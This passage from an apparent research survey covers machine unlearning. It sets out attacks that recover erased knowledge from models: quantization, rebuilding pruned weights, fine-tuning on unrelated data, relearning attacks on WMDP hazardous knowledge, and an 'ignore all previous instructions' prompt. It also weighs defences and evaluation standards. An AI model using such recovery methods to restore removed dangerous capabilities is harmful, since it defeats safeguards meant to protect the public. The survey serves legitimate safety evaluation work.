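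Later experiments support the finding but differ about which models are most at risk. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) again found that quantizing Llama 2 to 4 bits undid much of the unlearning, while 8 bits undid little. *DurableUn* (2026) ranks GradDiff as the method that forgets best on TOFU but is also the most fragile, with a fragility ratio of 18.9, though a ratio tends to be large when the starting score is close to zero. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) links resistance to how the model behaves at weight settings near the unlearned ones. If all nearby settings also forget the data, rounding to one of them undoes little of the unlearning.

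The storage problem affects what the 2024 result implies about NPO and gradient ascent, since better software might have made these methods more durable. It does not affect what the result implies about the tested models, because anyone could recover the passages by rounding those models' weights, without the original model or any text from the novels. If rounding fails to recover the passages, that is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because a large edit can hide knowledge just as a small one can.

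### What the zeros reveal

Pruning removes a concept by finding the weights most closely tied to it and setting them to zero. This erases their original values, but *Roots Beneath the Cut* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, March 2026) showed that the zeros mark where the concept was stored and that the surviving weights contain clues to the missing values.

Their attack treats each weight matrix as a table with gaps. If the table follows a few simple patterns, the remaining entries constrain the missing ones. Suppose the first row is (2, −4) and the second is (3, ?). If the rows are proportional, the missing number must be −6. Real weight matrices fit such patterns only roughly, so the method searches for a simple matrix $M$ that stays close to the known entries of $X$:

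$$\min_M \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|P_\Omega(X) - P_\Omega(M)\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|M\|_*.$$

$P_\Omega$ selects the known entries, and the second term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises complicated matrices.

The estimates predict the sizes of the missing weights poorly but get more than 70% of their signs right, compared with 50% for guessing. In a preliminary test, correct signs with random sizes restored erased objects far better than correct sizes with random signs. The attack therefore keeps the signs estimated with the most confidence and gives those weights the largest size found among the surviving weights of the same neuron.

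A classifier recognised the erased concepts in 8% of pictures on average before the attack and 54% after it. The attacker supplied no pictures or original weights and did no training. Zhang, Ding and colleagues compared several settings by their results, but choosing among them adds only a few bits of information, so the concepts must have remained in the rest of the network. Setting the pruned weights to random numbers instead of zero makes them harder to find.

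### Fine-tuning on school mathematics

Fine-tuning on data unrelated to the removed subject changes a model much more than rounding does. The experimenter who removed directions from six versions of Llama 3 also fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

| Removal method | WMDP biology: before | After | Gap recovered | MMLU: before | After |
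|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

The RMU model regained nearly all its biology score while its general knowledge declined slightly, so the gain was specific to what RMU had suppressed. The GradDiff model, by contrast, scored no better than guessing on MMLU before fine-tuning, so it could hardly answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems restored that general ability, and the biology score rose with it. The problems could not have taught the model biology, so much of the knowledge had probably survived, but the low biology score before fine-tuning was not evidence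 of targeted removal.

Multiple-choice scores also overstate how usable the knowledge is. When the experimenter removed directions from the two RMU models and read their explanations for newly correct answers, only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the chosen option. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern. Some of the faulty explanations came from the unlearning itself, since only 60% to 63% were sound even for questions the models had answered correctly throughout.

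RMU may be so easy to reverse because it adds a signal to the hidden states instead of removing one. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested both operations on the language model Zephyr-7B, using random directions. Training the model to add a random vector to its hidden states on forget-set text lowered its WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%. Training it to remove the hidden states' component along a random direction lowered the score only to 50.2%. A random direction has little to do with biology, so the larger drop must come from interference by the added vector. Further training on almost anything could weaken that interference and make the knowledge accessible again.

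Harmless data also led to recovery in other experiments. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes earlier work on image models in which fine-tuning on the retain set restored accuracy on the forgotten data after most removal methods, but not in a retrained model. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, every harmless dataset reversed some of the unlearning, and datasets that overlapped more with the unlearning data reversed more of it.

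But unrelated training does not always work. Lin and colleagues' vision-language model did not regain its forgotten names after retraining on up to 1,000 unrelated pictures. The choice of base model cannot fully explain such differences, because all six models in the table started from the same Llama 3 and still recovered between 14% and 92% of the gap, so the removal method clearly matters. The type of knowledge may matter too, since there are many more ways to work out an answer about a whole field than to recall the names of three people.

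The amount of training is another possible explanation. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, several times as many examples as Lin and colleagues used. But neither experiment shows whether more unrelated pictures would have restored the names, or whether 1,000 mathematics problems would have been enough to restore the biology knowledge. Testing this would require varying the number of examples and the length of training while keeping the model and removal method fixed.

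*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) proposes that the form of the new text matters more than its topic. Training on sentences built like the forgotten ones changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten text would. This could explain why a model that had unlearned business questions from MMLU recovered them after training on chemistry questions, which have the same format. The explanation is less convincing for the RMU result, since word problems with worked solutions do not look much like multiple-choice biology questions.

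### Image concepts that return by accident

Image generators can also regain erased concepts when users fine-tune them for ordinary purposes. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) used MACE to erase ten celebrities from an image generator and then fine-tuned it on other pictures. The celebrities returned in 16% of cases after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures, and in 12% after 20 training steps on 250 pictures. With this method, the celebrities returned more often as the number of pictures or steps increased. In another example, a model that had unlearned cars drew one in response to "A photo of an airplane". *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) confirms that erased concepts can return after fine-tuning.

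Unlearning more data can bring back material that was deleted earlier. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted 300 photographs of faces from a generator one after another, as a company might when handling a series of privacy requests. After each deletion, they compared the photograph with the model's attempt to reproduce it and counted it as forgotten if the similarity was below 0.7. They repeated the comparison after the last deletion.

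After the later deletion requests, the model could again reproduce 7.9% of the photographs it had initially forgotten when the deletion method was SISS, and 53.9% when it was EraseDiff. Those requests concerned other people and never used the deleted photographs, and ordinary knowledge of faces could hardly produce such a close copy of a particular face. The first deletion must therefore have left most of the information about the recovered photographs in the model.

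Kim and colleagues could partly predict which photographs would return. For each deleted photograph, they searched for a slightly altered version that the model could denoise more accurately. The photograph's score was the fraction by which the model's average error fell, so a drop from 0.10 to 0.06 would score 0.4. When a photograph that returned was compared with one that stayed forgotten, the one that returned had the higher score 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the deletion method. Chance would give 50%. The score is too unreliable for deciding whether a particular person's photograph is gone, but a developer could use it to choose which deletions to check again after later updates.

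## What a recovery proves about erasure

An attack can seem to bring back a removed fact or picture for several reasons. The simplest is that the unlearned model had it all along. The attack may also have supplied it, as soft prompts do when they make a model output random strings. Another model may have supplied it, as when the original model helps to extract text from an exactly retrained model that never saw it. The unlearned model may have rebuilt it from related knowledge it was meant to keep. Or the score may have risen without any knowledge returning.

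Several of these explanations can be partly true of the same result. The table lists the evidence that would point to each one. The control is a never-trained model subjected to the same attack.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The knowledge was in the weights | The unlearned model recovers more than the control, including facts that the attacker did not supply and nobody could guess |
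| The attack supplied it | The control recovers as much, and neither model recovers anything outside the attacker's data |
| Another model supplied it | The control recovers as much with the other model's help, and nothing returns without that help |
| The model rebuilt it | The control recovers as much although the attacker gave no details, while arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, stay lost |
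| The score rose without knowledge | Written answers do not improve, or scores on unrelated subjects rise by as much |

### How much a control can rebuild

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) attacked, without using any images, image classifiers that had unlearned one class. These classifiers turn an image into a vector of features, and their last layer uses that vector to give each class a score. The attack feeds random vectors into the last layer. It keeps the vectors that the layer most confidently assigns to a remaining class and labels them with that class. It also keeps the vectors that the layer assigns least confidently, which tend to lie near the borders between classes, and labels them as the forgotten class. It then retrains the last layer on both groups.

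The table shows the percentage of new pictures of the forgotten class that each model recognised after the attack, averaged over ten choices of class. Before the attack, every figure was below 4% except SalUn's 8.4% on CIFAR-10.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Finetune (trains further on the other classes) | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
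| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

The control was never trained on the class, and the attacker had no pictures of it. The control's 33% on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from features it had learned for the other nine classes, which also help to separate the tenth. Its accuracy on those nine fell by less than three points, so the last layer had not started assigning everything to the tenth.

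A recovery of 32% after Finetune is therefore no evidence of leftover knowledge, while 95% after DELETE is strong evidence. On TinyImageNet, four of the five unlearned models recovered less than the control. The paper's main comparison can give a different impression because it reports the largest excess over the control among the ten classes. It uses a score from 0 to 1 that combines recovery with accuracy on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, Finetune exceeds the control by 0.18 on this score, although Finetune's average recovery is slightly lower than the control's.

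### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

Few developers can retrain a language model, so evaluators use indirect measures instead, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (October 2024), Deeb and Roger proposed a test that often does not need a retrained model, because it uses facts that the attack cannot teach.

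To test whether unlearning erased facts from a model, researchers start with a list of facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about each other, such as that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They split the list at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$, and make the model unlearn both. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. If the model can now answer the questions in $V$, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning, because $T$ does not contain them. Training on $T$ can bring them back because the developer hid both parts with the same procedure, and undoing it for one part tends to undo it for the other.

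The test assumes that the original model had learned the facts, that the facts are independent, and that one mechanism hides them all. It can falsely detect leftover knowledge if the facts are not independent, and it can miss remaining knowledge if a separate mechanism hides each fact.

Suppose the list has 100 questions with four options each, 80 in $T$ and 20 in $V$. After unlearning, the model answers 6 of the 20 correctly, about as many as by guessing. After training on $T$ it answers 16. The original model, also trained on $T$, answers 18. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the ratio of the last two accuracies:

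$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on } V \text{ after training on } T}{\text{accuracy of the original model on } V \text{ after training on } T} = \frac{16/20}{18/20} \approx 89\%.$$

A control that never learned the facts should still answer about 5 questions correctly after training on $T$. If it answered 12 correctly, $T$ would be revealing some of the answers or teaching the model how to take the test, and that would explain most of the apparent recovery. The ratio does not subtract lucky guesses, so a control with 5 correct answers already has a recovery rate of 28%.

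Deeb and Roger ran the test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They removed the facts with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, allowing at most 5% damage to other knowledge. On dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and a filtered version of WMDP, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when they applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, training on $T$ still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

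The results were different for invented facts. The researchers generated random names and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then removed them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it stayed below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on $T$, so the lower rates are about what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, tests built on invented facts, such as TOFU, make removal methods look better than they are.

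In an earlier version of the experiment, the attack had seemed to recover the forgotten birthdays, but a few names appeared twice in the data with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. They do not explain why so few duplicates had such a large effect.

### Where independence fails

Few existing test sets meet the independence condition. WMDP contains pairs of near-identical questions, including two about the purpose of the same program file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785, deliberately discarding many that probably would not have affected the test. The condition is even harder to meet for skills. Practice on some programming problems helps with others, so nobody can divide the ability to program into two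 independent halves.

TOFU also fails because its questions share the patterns that Feng and colleagues found. The opposite problem arises when a test keeps the forget and retain sets too far apart. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) loosely connected the two sets and found that either the removed information was still accessible or the model had lost more of its other knowledge than the original benchmark indicated.

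The retraining data need not be completely independent of the removed material if nobody could deduce the answer from that data. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a Llama 2 model unlearn the Harry Potter novels, then trained it on passages from them, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". After unlearning, the model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After the retraining, it answered "Hermione Granger". The passages were about her friends and her school, but a model that had never been trained on her name could not have deduced it from them.

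The attack recovered such names more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when the unlearning had gone further. More training did not always help the attacker. On TOFU, where the target was the title of an invented book, the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

Later work has kept the split but changed the score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the split on the historical dates and the filtered WMDP, and reports the accuracy after the attack minus the accuracy before it. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports the same difference on the random birthdays. In the example above, the difference would be 50 percentage points. But a model that had hardly forgotten anything might go from 80% to 85% and look very resistant, because the difference is only 5 points. Readers therefore need the accuracy before the attack to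 interpret the difference.

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* also reports that the filtered WMDP has 3,668 questions, which is the size of the full set. If its experiments used the full set, duplicate questions in $T$ could have revealed answers to questions in $V$.

### A plumber without his name

An image generator can often assemble an erased character from parts that it was supposed to keep, so pictures have no equivalent of a random birthday. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) erased the video-game character Mario from Stable Diffusion and then tested the resulting models with two sets of prompts. One set named him, and the other described a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick moustache, blue overalls and white gloves. A vision-language model compared each picture with a reference image of Mario and rated the resemblance, reported here on a scale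 of 100.

| Erasure method | Prompt with his name | Description without his name |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 | 77.3 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 48.5 |
| AP | 6.1 | 38.1 |
| AGE | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 1.4 |

A generator that had never seen Mario could presumably draw something quite like him if asked for a moustached man in a red hat and blue overalls, so part of the resemblance may come from the model rebuilding him from the description. But the description also mentioned Nintendo and the Mushroom Kingdom, where Mario's games take place. Captions of Mario pictures probably contain both, so these words could have led an erased model to a stored image of him by another route.

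Pham, Truong and colleagues did not run the description through a generator trained without Mario. That test would show how much of the resemblance the description alone can produce. If the pictures showed details that the prompt leaves out, such as the letter M on his cap, the model must have used more than the description.

ACE is a useful comparison because its model did not draw Mario from the description, though it still scored 89 on ten other characters. If the description alone were enough to rebuild Mario, this model should have drawn him too. However, ACE may have taught the model to avoid anything that looks like Mario, including pictures it could otherwise have assembled from hats and moustaches.

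The reason for the erasure determines whether this counts as a failure. A company that owns a character will object to a close likeness wherever it came from, but someone who wants to know whether the model still stores the character needs the control.

### Right answers without the knowledge

On a multiple-choice test, an attack can produce newly correct answers just by changing the model's guesses. Suppose a model guesses on 100 questions with four options each and gets 25 right. If an attack makes it guess again, about a quarter of the 75 wrong answers, or 19, become right. About as many right answers become wrong, so the total hardly changes. Even when the total rises, some of the newly correct answers will be lucky guesses.

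That may be why, after the experimenter removed directions from the two RMU models' hidden states, so many of their newly correct answers on WMDP biology had faulty explanations. The table gives the breakdown.

| Model and answers | Explanation supports the answer | Explanation does not support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
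| RMU with ILU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU with ILU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

In the original model, only about 7% of explanations contradicted the answer or made no sense. The sample is too small to show how far the multiple-choice scores overstate the recovery. All the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 explanations per group. With that few, the true share of supported new answers for RMU could be between about 23% and 59%.

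The way answers are scored can also change which removal method seems to work. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on retained data and tested them on WMDP biology. The models came close to the original's accuracy when scored on the probabilities of the letters A to D, but recovered much less when scored on the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially after NPO. In another test, they searched for short strings that would lead a model to the right answer. RMU and NPO both made this harder when the model only had to choose a letter, but when it had to write the answer out, the search succeeded more often after NPO than on the original model.

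### What a failed attack shows

If a recovery survives these checks, the removal has failed, even if other attacks fail to recover the capability. A failed attack shows only that the attack did not work. Deeb and Roger mention that linear probes found little hazardous knowledge in RMU models, but other researchers later extracted it from such models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

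They also tested RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's hidden states for harmful text so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore the harmful knowledge. They had to search a wider range of training settings than for other methods, but the attacked model then did as well on the held-out facts as the original model with the same training. With a narrower search, a tester could have reported that the knowledge was gone.

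A failed attack is better evidence of erasure if the same attack has worked on a model known to still contain the removed knowledge. To build one, Deeb and Roger taught random birthdays to the first half of a model's layers until the model answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays using only the second half. Accuracy on these fell to 35%, while the model still answered 82% of the questions about other people's birthdays. Because the first half was frozen, it still contained the unlearned birthdays, and training on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

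This shows that the test can find knowledge even when a model hides only some birthdays. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it could still miss facts that a model hides one by one in different places.

Measuring how much the model has changed does not show whether the knowledge was erased either. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how strongly each weight affects a model's prediction loss on a given text, before and after unlearning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.1% for the WMDP text it was supposed to remove and by 6.0% for related text it was supposed to leave alone. They treat a large change as evidence that the model's structure has shifted, but the knowledge could still be there.

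### Three standards of success

Researchers who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about whether a model has unlearned something, because they hold it to different standards.

The most demanding standard is that nothing should be left in the weights. Deeb and Roger define this with a question whose answer could have been different, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

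$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much the unlearned weights reveal about the answer. In a world where the organisation had been founded a year later, unlearning would have to produce the same distribution of weights. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require so much, since it could be enough to make dangerous information very hard to reach. They prefer the stricter goal because testers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach.

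*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) also calls for permanent removal, but defines it as leaving an attacker unable to recover the information by fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because fine-tuning can teach a model almost any fact, and the CIFAR-10 control recovered a third of a class it had never seen.

Another standard is that the unlearned model should match a model retrained without the data. Triantafillou and colleagues defend it for the removal of particular examples, where the aim is to undo only what those examples added. They describe that contribution with a memorisation score. Write $f$ for a model trained on all the data and $f_{-x}$ for one trained without the example $x$, which has the label $y$. The score is

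$$\Pr[f(x) = y] - \Pr[f_{-x}(x) = y].$$

If someone has mislabelled a photograph of a cat as "chair", a model will call it a chair only if it was trained on that example, so the score is close to 1. For a correctly labelled photograph of a cat, the score is close to 0, because the model can learn the right label from the other cats in the data.

The formal version of this standard compares the weights, but evaluators usually compare only behaviour, so a model can pass even if the knowledge is only hidden. The standard also requires agreement on what the reference model should not have seen. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that when the target is a whole concept, nobody may be able to list every example to leave out. Ataee and Triantafillou place TOFU and MUSE's news articles closer to removing examples and WMDP closer to removing a capability. MUSE's Harry Potter novels fall in between,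 because the passages to be removed also make up one fictional world.

A third possible standard is that recovering the knowledge should take as much training as learning it for the first time. Researchers have long counted the training steps needed for relearning, but Deeb and Roger object that such a count means little without a baseline. If an unlearned model reaches 80% in 10 steps, the knowledge could be hidden or merely easy to learn, but it was probably hidden if a control model that never learned it needs 200 steps. Dehghani and colleagues come closest to defending this standard, although they hold the attack fixed and compare how much each model recovers. A defence that slows down all fine-tuning could meet the standard without removing anything.

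The table applies the three standards to some of the results above, and to the RULE model that leaked almost nothing when researchers sampled 128 answers to each question.

| Result | Nothing left in the weights | Same behaviour as a retrained model | As costly as learning afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetune on CIFAR-10: 0% before the attack, 32% after it; control 0% and 33% | No evidence of failure | Passes | Passes on average |
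| DELETE on CIFAR-10: 0% before the attack, 95% after it; control 0% and 33% | Fails | Passes if nobody attacks it | Fails |
| RULE on TOFU: 4% of answers leaked; retrained model 62% | Undecided | Fails | Undecided |

Each standard suits a different purpose. If a person asks a company to delete their record, a model that matches one retrained without the record gives them what they would have had if the company had never used it, provided the match also holds under attack. For dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can download, how hard the knowledge is to recover matters most, since an attacker has no reason to care whether the model remembered it or relearned it.

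*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that confusing removal with suppression leads to mistaken ideas about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. If an attack on the weights succeeds, a developer who promised removal has broken that promise, but one who promised only suppression has not.

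## Removal methods built to resist recovery

Most removal methods train a model until its answers look right. Suppose one part of a network multiplies two numbers and a single weight passes the product to the output. Setting that weight to zero removes multiplication from the model's answers, but further training can bring it back by restoring that one weight, whereas a new network would have to learn to multiply. Real skills do not depend on a single weight, but an edit has the same weakness if it changes the answers and leaves most of the computation in place. That may be why rounding a model's weights or training it on school mathematics can undo some removals.

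Developers have tried to prevent recovery by copying a model's behaviour into freshly initialised weights, limiting what the edit changes, simulating attacks during unlearning, or leaving the subject out of the pretraining data.

### Copying the answers into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues tested whether training a model to produce the right outputs is enough to remove a capability. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and chose Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained an oracle model of the same design on only the English data. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions nearly matched. For comparison, they trained another model from random weights to imitate the oracle.

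All three models were then fine-tuned on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened when the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The outputs had been practically identical before fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from the weights. A removal method that only trains outputs can therefore match a retrained model's behaviour almost exactly and still leave the skill easy to recover.

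A developer with a real model has no oracle for a student to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used a teacher unlearned with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. A student with random weights then learned to match the teacher's predictions. The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Students resisted relearning less well when their teachers had been poorly unlearned. This happened with RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher kept 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt.

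Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), computes the student's starting weights as

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model and $N$ is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a network. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from scratch. At $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.06 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. Most of the damage at this setting comes from shrinking the weights, not from the noise. The student then trains on the unlearned model's predictions until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set.

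Damaging the model more made the removed skill harder to relearn, but the damage then took more training to repair. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped, while arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

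The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma 2 2B but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff between resisting relearning and preserving MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little to repair the model, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They tested only fine-tuning attacks. A partly damaged copy inherits some of the old weights, so steering or a soft prompt might still recover knowledge from it even when relearning is slow.

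One of the researchers later argued that removal that withstands a determined attacker may always take a lot of compute, because the same weights support many abilities and dismantling one means rebuilding much of the network. UNDO fits this view, since it took about 30% of the compute of training from scratch to reach half of the filtered model's robustness.

Critics objected that distilling an unlearned model is close to retraining on filtered data. If the teacher outputs noise on text about the removed subject and normal predictions elsewhere, it is in effect a classifier that filters the student's training data. A developer could instead label a small sample, train an ordinary classifier on it and exclude the text it flags from training.

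Distillation on filtered text can still leak information that the filter was meant to remove, because a teacher's predictions can contain more than the text does. Suppose a harmless sentence says that a firm has a warehouse in Leeds, and the teacher was also trained on text about a secret one in Hull. After "a warehouse in", the teacher may give Hull a noticeable probability, so the student can learn about the secret warehouse from a sentence that no filter would remove. Unlearning the secret in the teacher first reduces this leak, but ordinary pretraining on filtered text avoids it because there is no teacher. Distillation is therefore most attractive to developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, since they only have to add the unlearning step.

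### Distillation into the old weights

The fresh weights matter more than the distillation. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) distils into the original model's own weights. The teacher is the original model with an added instruction to answer as if it had never known Harry Potter. The student learns to match the teacher's scores without the instruction, but only for the 1,000 tokens the teacher ranks highest as the start of its reply. Training uses 100 questions about the novels and no answers. On 500 test questions, the overlap between the student's answers and the true answers fell from 40.0 to 6.0 on a scale of 100.

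Zhong and colleagues' reverse-engineering attack is a prompt that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions. It raised the teacher's score from 4.5 to 37.6, but the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. The test confirms that the student's refusals no longer depend on the added prompt, but it provides almost no evidence about what the weights contain, because the student has no previous instruction to ignore.

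Zhong and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, but jailbreaks are also prompts. Fine-tuning would be a more demanding test, because the student started from weights that encoded the novels. Supplying the first words of an answer would also be more demanding, because the training targeted only the start of the reply.

### Restricting the edit

Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU) adds a second round of training to an image generator that has already had a concept erased. Aladawi and colleagues adapted it from image classifiers. They first run the erased model on prompts for concepts to keep, and record the inputs $r_i$ to each layer as row vectors. From these they compute

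$$C = \sum_i r_i^\top r_i, \qquad P = MM^\top, \qquad G \leftarrow G - GP.$$

The columns of $M$ are the main directions of $C$ that together account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total. $G$ is the gradient for the layer's weights, and the last step removes the part of it that would change the layer's output for inputs along those directions. If all the recorded inputs lie along (1, 0), a gradient of (0.3, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5), and the update leaves the layer's output for an input of (2, 0) unchanged.

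The projection applies to the developer's own 100 training steps and protects the model's behaviour on the concepts to keep. Anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards uses ordinary gradients, so the mathematics does not support Aladawi and colleagues' claim that the method guarantees later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. For models erased with ESD, the extra steps also continue the erasing, which could account for part of any improvement.

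To test the method, Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ten stages on up to 500 pictures, starting with subjects close to the erased concept and moving to more distant ones. They counted the concept as recovered when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's. They also tested Meta-Unlearning, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning and degrades related harmless concepts if someone tries to relearn the erased one. The percentages in the table are the highest recognition rates during fine-tuning.

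| Erased model | No protection | PGU | Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh's style | Returned at stage 6 (71.4%) | Did not return (28.6%) | Returned at stage 7 (35.2%) |
| ESD-u, golf ball | Returned at stage 1 (75.0%) | Returned at stage 4 (40.0%) | Did not return (22.5%) |
| ESD-x, golf ball | Returned at stage 4 (55.0%) | Returned at stage 4 | Not given |

PGU only narrowly counts as completely protecting Van Gogh's style, since 28.6% is just below the threshold. Its result for golf balls depended on which concepts it was set to keep. Golf balls did not return until stage 4 when those concepts were ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs, but they returned at stage 2 when the concepts were tennis balls and other sports balls, which look less like golf balls. PGU took about six minutes and Meta-Unlearning about two hours.

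No setting helped for golf balls erased with ESD-x. Aladawi and colleagues explain that ESD-x changes only cross-attention, so fine-tuning only has to restore the link between the words and the picture. PGU protects an erasure but does not make it deeper. They tested PGU only against fine-tuning, and an attacker with a learned word or reversed guidance would not need to wait for the concept to return by itself.

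### Rehearsing the attack

Latent Adversarial Unlearning trains a language model against an attacker who changes its hidden states. Yuan, Jin and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, write the contest as

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa}\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x,\,y,\,\delta)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss on the forgotten answer $y$ to the question $x$ when the attacker adds the vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at one layer. For each batch, training first uses a few optimisation steps to search for the $\delta$ of length at most $\kappa$ that makes the answer most likely. It then updates the weights to make the answer unlikely even with that $\delta$ added. If the answer's loss is 6 but the best $\delta$ lowers it to 1, the adversarial method raises the loss from 1, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would raise it from 6, where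 the answer already looks forgotten.

Yuan and colleagues added this step to gradient ascent and NPO and made Llama 3 models forget real people, such as J. K. Rowling. The average overlap with the true answers, on a scale of 100, was 76.9 for the original model, 40.3 with ordinary NPO and 15.5 with the adversarial version. Scores also fell on questions about closely related subjects, which the models were meant to remember, from 87.6 for the original model to 75.1 with ordinary NPO and 63.3 with the adversarial version. The drop from ordinary NPO to the adversarial version is 15.7%, although the loss given in the paper's abstract is less than 11.6%. General reasoning scores hardly changed.

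To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues optimised a string of tokens to follow each question. The string raised the scores of the adversarially trained models roughly half as much as those of the ordinary NPO models. The optimiser had access to the test questions and their answers, so the string may have supplied some of the information it seemed to recover from the models.

Neither the training nor this test covers changes to the weights, but O'Brien and colleagues tested a related defence against them. It combines latent adversarial training with circuit breaking, which turns the hidden states for unwanted text at right angles to their original direction. The defence held up well against attacks that alter hidden states, but fine-tuning on Wikitext, which is unrelated to the removed biology, quickly made it ineffective.

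### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

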